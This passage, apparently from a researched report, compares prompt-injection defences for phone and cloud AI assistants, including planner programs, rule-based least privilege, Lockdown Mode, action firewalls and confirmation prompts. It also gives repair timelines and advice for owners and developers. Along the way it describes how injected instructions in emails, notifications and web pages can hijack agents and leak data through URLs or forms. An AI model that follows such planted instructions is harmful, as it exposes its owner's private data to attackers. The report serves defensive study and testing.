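If the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, that instruction has no effect, because the program has no step for it. A cleverer attacker might pose as the plumber, ask for the owner's tax return and give an unfamiliar address. The second model could extract both details as the attacker hoped, but the rule in step 4 would block the message. The rule would also block a message to the real plumber at a new address, unless the owner made an exception.

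In its developers' tests, CaMeL stopped every attack of the kind it was designed to stop. It completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and used almost three times as many tokens. Ma and colleagues found it the most effective overall of the ten defences they tested, but it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models.

*Twin Agent* (2026) explains part of this drawback. A plan written before the agent reads anything can't use what the agent later discovers. If the owner asks for help with everything on a to-do list, the planner can't specify the steps until something reads the list, and letting the list change the plan brings back some of the risk of prompt injection.

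CaMeL also does not prevent some attacks. The second model can still produce a false summary, which the owner may believe. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that private information can also leak indirectly, for instance when an outsider can tell from the program's behaviour which of two paths it took.

This design doesn't require a server, but the planner has to write correct programs, and the 77% figure comes from o3, a large cloud model from OpenAI. A phone-sized planner might make more mistakes, and tripling the number of tokens would slow the phone and use more battery.

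### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a program only the powers it needs for its current task. Hardy's capabilities serve the same purpose. Progent, a system for AI agents, applies least privilege through a list of rules for each request, and ordinary software checks every tool call against those rules.

In its developers' tests, Progent cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. Ma and colleagues' adapted attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against it, compared with 52.4% against an agent with no defence. Progent lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by at most 7 percentage points. Its main weakness is that a language model writes its rules, so a badly written rule could let an attack through.

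Progent's strict rules may also protect agents that run on small models. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* tested it with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to beat it succeeded 2.6% of the time. The test used a single handwritten attack template, so an attacker who used the model's weights to optimise the wording might succeed more often.

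The wording of the owner's request matters as well. Ma and colleagues divided requests into three kinds:

- The user specifies everything, as in "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street."
- The user names the action but leaves details to a document, as in "Pay the bill in this file."
- The user leaves the action itself to outside text, as in "Do all the tasks on my to-do list at this web address."

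With no defence, fixed attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time on the vaguest requests, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% on the other two kinds. PIGuard didn't remove this difference. Adapted attacks got past it 54.2% of the time on the vaguest requests and 17.3% of the time on fully specified ones. If the owner has told the agent to do whatever a page asks, an attacker can add another item to the page.

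Progent kept successful attacks at or below 11% for all three kinds of request. When the request was vague, it often did this by limiting the agent to read-only access, which protected the owner but meant they might have to do the tasks themselves.

### Blocking the ways out

Another defence is to close the routes by which stolen data leaves, the third part of Willison's lethal trifecta. OpenAI does this with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), it launched for organisations in February and began rolling out to personal accounts in June.

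In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages instead of live ones. If an injected instruction tells it to open the attacker's page with the owner's alarm code in the address, no live request leaves OpenAI's network, so the code doesn't reach the attacker's server. The setting also turns off agent mode and deep research, and stops ChatGPT from retrieving images from the web or downloading files.

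Willison (2026) approved of Lockdown Mode because its restrictions are fixed and don't depend on another AI model's judgement. He also said the mode implies that ordinary ChatGPT doesn't offer robust protection against a determined data thief. OpenAI has not published a success rate for attacks with the mode switched on.

OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists several gaps in the setting's protection. Hostile text in an uploaded file can still distort an answer. Data may still leak through apps that an organisation's administrator has allowed. The setting doesn't restrict network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also doesn't change whether OpenAI may train on the user's conversations.

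A phone could apply most of these restrictions without a server, by blocking an assistant's connections or never giving it any. But browsing stored pages requires somebody to keep the copies, and they will usually learn which pages the user reads.

Mozilla chose a narrower restriction after Brave's attack on Tabstack, in which the cloud agent copied a conversation into a stranger's web form. Mozilla added what it calls an action firewall between the model's decisions and the browser. The firewall checks the type of each form field, where the text going into it came from, and whether a person approved it, and it ignores the wording on the page.

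The agent can still use search boxes and date pickers, but it can't fill in free-text or sensitive fields without permission. Searches can only go to the site the agent is already on, so an attacker can't label a form "search" and use it to send data elsewhere. When the firewall blocks something, it shows the user a message explaining how to allow it, but hides the message from the model. Otherwise, a hostile page might get the agent to persuade the user to turn the protection off.

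Developers who use Tabstack can list sites they trust or disable the firewall, and either choice reopens part of the risk. Mozilla also began putting tags around web text to mark it as external. The tags are a structural boundary, as Mozilla says, but the protection still depends on how the model handles the tagged text. The results for spotlighting suggest that the firewall is the more dependable part of the fix.

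### Asking the owner

Confirmation prompts work with either a local or a cloud model, provided the owner sees an accurate description of the action. Android Developers recommends an approval dialogue before an app sends a message, makes a purchase or changes a setting at a model's suggestion.

Gemini asks for confirmation before buying anything, according to Google's *Android's Agentic Future*. While Gemini is operating an app, the user can watch each step, and a notification that can't be dismissed shows that it is still working. Watching the steps could reveal that the agent has been hijacked, but people usually delegate a task so that they don't have to watch it.

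None of the ten defences that Ma and colleagues tested relied on asking a person to confirm an action, so there is no comparable figure for how well confirmation works. Its main drawback is that it demands the owner's attention. A person who approves twenty harmless requests a day may stop reading them, so developers should ask for confirmation only before actions that are hard to undo. They also shouldn't treat a spoken "yes" as clear consent, as SafeBreach showed with Gemini.

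### How long repairs took

Three attacks described earlier have public dates for both the report and the fix.

| | Apple's on-device model | Gemini's notifications | Tabstack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 15 October 2025 | 17 August 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| Fix released or confirmed | 24 March 2026 | 14 November 2025 | 1 June 2026 |
| Time taken | 160 days | 89 days | 19 days |
| How the fix arrived | System update | Change on Google's servers | Change to the cloud service |

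The local product took longest to fix. Apple had to include the patch in iOS 26.4 and the matching Mac update, and RSAC urged people on older versions to install them. The Hacker News (2026) notes that Gemini users had nothing to install, because Google made the change on its servers.

However, the dates don't show that the model's location caused the difference, because the three companies were repairing different flaws. Google improved a filter, while Mozilla rebuilt part of a browsing engine. Tabstack was also a recently released product with one badly exposed function, whereas Apple had to change software on a very large number of devices. heise online reports that Apple also changed Private Cloud Compute, so even its repair wasn't confined to the device.

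The end dates also mean different things. Apple's is the day an update became available, and many people would have installed it later. Google's is the day it confirmed the fix, which may have worked earlier. Tabstack's is the day Mozilla deployed its changes, which Brave checked independently.

Repair times vary within one company too. Mozilla acknowledged another injection flaw, in Firefox's AI features, on 21 October 2025, and CyberInsider reports that discussions continued until April 2026. An attacker could hide instructions in a long page title, which Firefox included in the user's prompt to a chatbot. Mozilla limited the length of the titles in response. Firefox runs on the user's computer, so this case is consistent with local software taking longer to repair, but the two Mozilla flaws were also very different.

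A better comparison would use similar flaws in a local product and a cloud product from the same company. It would measure the time until most users were protected, as well as the time to release a fix.

### Central monitoring and its price

Cloud services have advantages in defence. A provider that can read requests may notice the same strange sentence in thousands of inboxes, block it for everyone and warn the people affected. A phone working alone has access only to its owner's messages, so the first hostile email looks like an isolated case.

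The provider has to see requests to monitor them this way, and the main reason for using a local model was to keep people's messages from the company. With a private cloud, the provider gives up most of this monitoring but can still update its servers quickly. It could also count blocked attacks without reading the text, though it would have less information for dealing with new ones.

Central control also creates a single point of failure. If an attacker gets past the provider's filter, the same text may work against every customer until the provider notices, and a faulty update can weaken everyone's protection. Identical phones running the same model have much of the same problem, but an attacker still has to reach each phone with a hostile message.

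A phone maker could combine some of the advantages of on-device and cloud AI by running filters on the device and sending frequent small updates, much as antivirus companies do. The phone wouldn't have to send anyone's email to a server, but the maker would still learn about new attacks mostly from researchers and users who chose to report them.

### What phone owners can do

Owners can't retrain a model or add a system like CaMeL, but they can reduce what an assistant reads and does. The following steps address different attacks.

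| Step | Attack it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude an app from Siri | Hostile text in that app, and theft of its contents through Siri | Attacks through other apps |
| Stop Gemini from reading notifications | Hostile text in notifications | Hostile emails, invitations and web pages |
| Turn off Gemini's access to the screen | Hostile text on the screen | Text that Gemini reads in other ways |
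| Turn off Gemini on the lock screen | Someone holding the locked phone | Hostile text that Gemini reads after the owner unlocks it |
| Turn on Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT | Theft of data by an injected instruction | False or distorted answers |
| Install system updates | Attacks the maker has already fixed | New attacks |

The advice for iPhones changed in October 2026. When the new Siri arrived with iOS 27, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, recommended turning off "Show Content in Search" app by app in settings. This didn't stop Siri from reading an app that was open on the screen. Apple then added an Excluded Apps list in iOS 27.2. Klosowski (2026) welcomed the list in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI* as something EFF had campaigned for.

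A phone's owner can exclude apps from Siri in Settings, under Siri. *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026) explains that Siri can't read the contents of an excluded app, even when the app is on the screen. An owner who excludes Messages therefore can't ask Siri to read or answer texts. EFF's main concern was that private conversations might leave the phone for processing on a server, but the setting should also help against prompt injection. Siri can't follow an instruction in a message it never reads, and an instruction hidden elsewhere can't make it search the excluded messages.

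Owners have to choose which apps to exclude, and the same update lets Siri read more by default, including voicemails and Safari's browsing history. Someone worried about injection might start by excluding apps that hold sensitive data or receive messages from strangers. People who don't want the new Siri can go back to the older version for now.

On Android, the most direct protection against SafeBreach's attack is to stop Gemini from reading notifications. According to The Hacker News, owners can either disconnect Utilities in Gemini's Connected Apps settings or withdraw the Google app's "Notification read, reply & control" permission. By October, EFF was describing a Connected Apps setting named Device Assistance, which lets Gemini read notifications but is also needed for basic jobs such as setting a timer. People who use those features may therefore be better off withdrawing the notification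 permission.

Gemini's access to the screen has a separate switch, "Use screen and app data", which applies to all apps. The secure messaging app Signal doesn't connect to Gemini directly, but Gemini may still access Signal messages in notifications or on the screen if the owner has allowed those features. EFF argues that companies should process notifications on the device. That would keep the messages from the provider, but a hostile notification could still influence the local model.

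The lock-screen settings protect against a thief or a nosy colleague. Google provides one switch for using Gemini without unlocking the phone and another for calls and messages. Turning both off is sensible given the flaw that let people send texts from locked phones. According to PhoneArena, users had been reporting that flaw for almost two months.

Owners can also make their requests more specific, which costs nothing. "Tell me when this invoice is due" gives a stranger's instructions in the email less chance to redirect the assistant than "Deal with this email" does. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that specific requests lower the risk, although they tested simulated agents rather than phone assistants.

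### What app developers can do

An app developer who uses the phone's built-in model usually can't change how the model was trained, but decides what it can read and which tools it can call. Android Developers' guidance covers several of the defences above, and the evidence for them varies.

Its advice to define the model's role clearly and mark outside text is easy to follow, and should reduce accidental mistakes and crude attacks. Adaptive attackers nearly always beat similar measures, so a developer shouldn't rely on them to protect anything valuable. Google (2026) likewise warns people building agents for its Chrome browser that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model. It adds that even a trustworthy website can pass on hostile text, for example in a user's comment.

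Limiting the model's tools does more to prevent data theft. If the model can look up only one contact at a time, as the guidance recommends, an injected instruction can't copy the whole address book in one step, though the attacker could still ask for a particular person. Approval dialogues help prevent unwanted messages and purchases.

Android Developers also recommends checking the model's output before displaying it. An app that expects a short summary can reject an answer that is too long or contains commands. It can also convert any web code in the answer into plain text. The guidance suggests this conversion to prevent malicious code from running in the app, but converting the code should also stop the app from loading an image whose address contains stolen data. Neither measure would catch a false summary of the right length.

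Finally, developers should regularly test their own apps with attacks, including some that adapt to the app's defences. Ma and colleagues have released their testing software, so a small company can run such tests without inventing the attacks itself. Testing is harder for agents that read the screen. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that few earlier tests of web agents used attacks tailored to each defence. Its attacks use pop-ups whose visible text hides their purpose, so a filter that looks only for suspicious wording could easily miss them.
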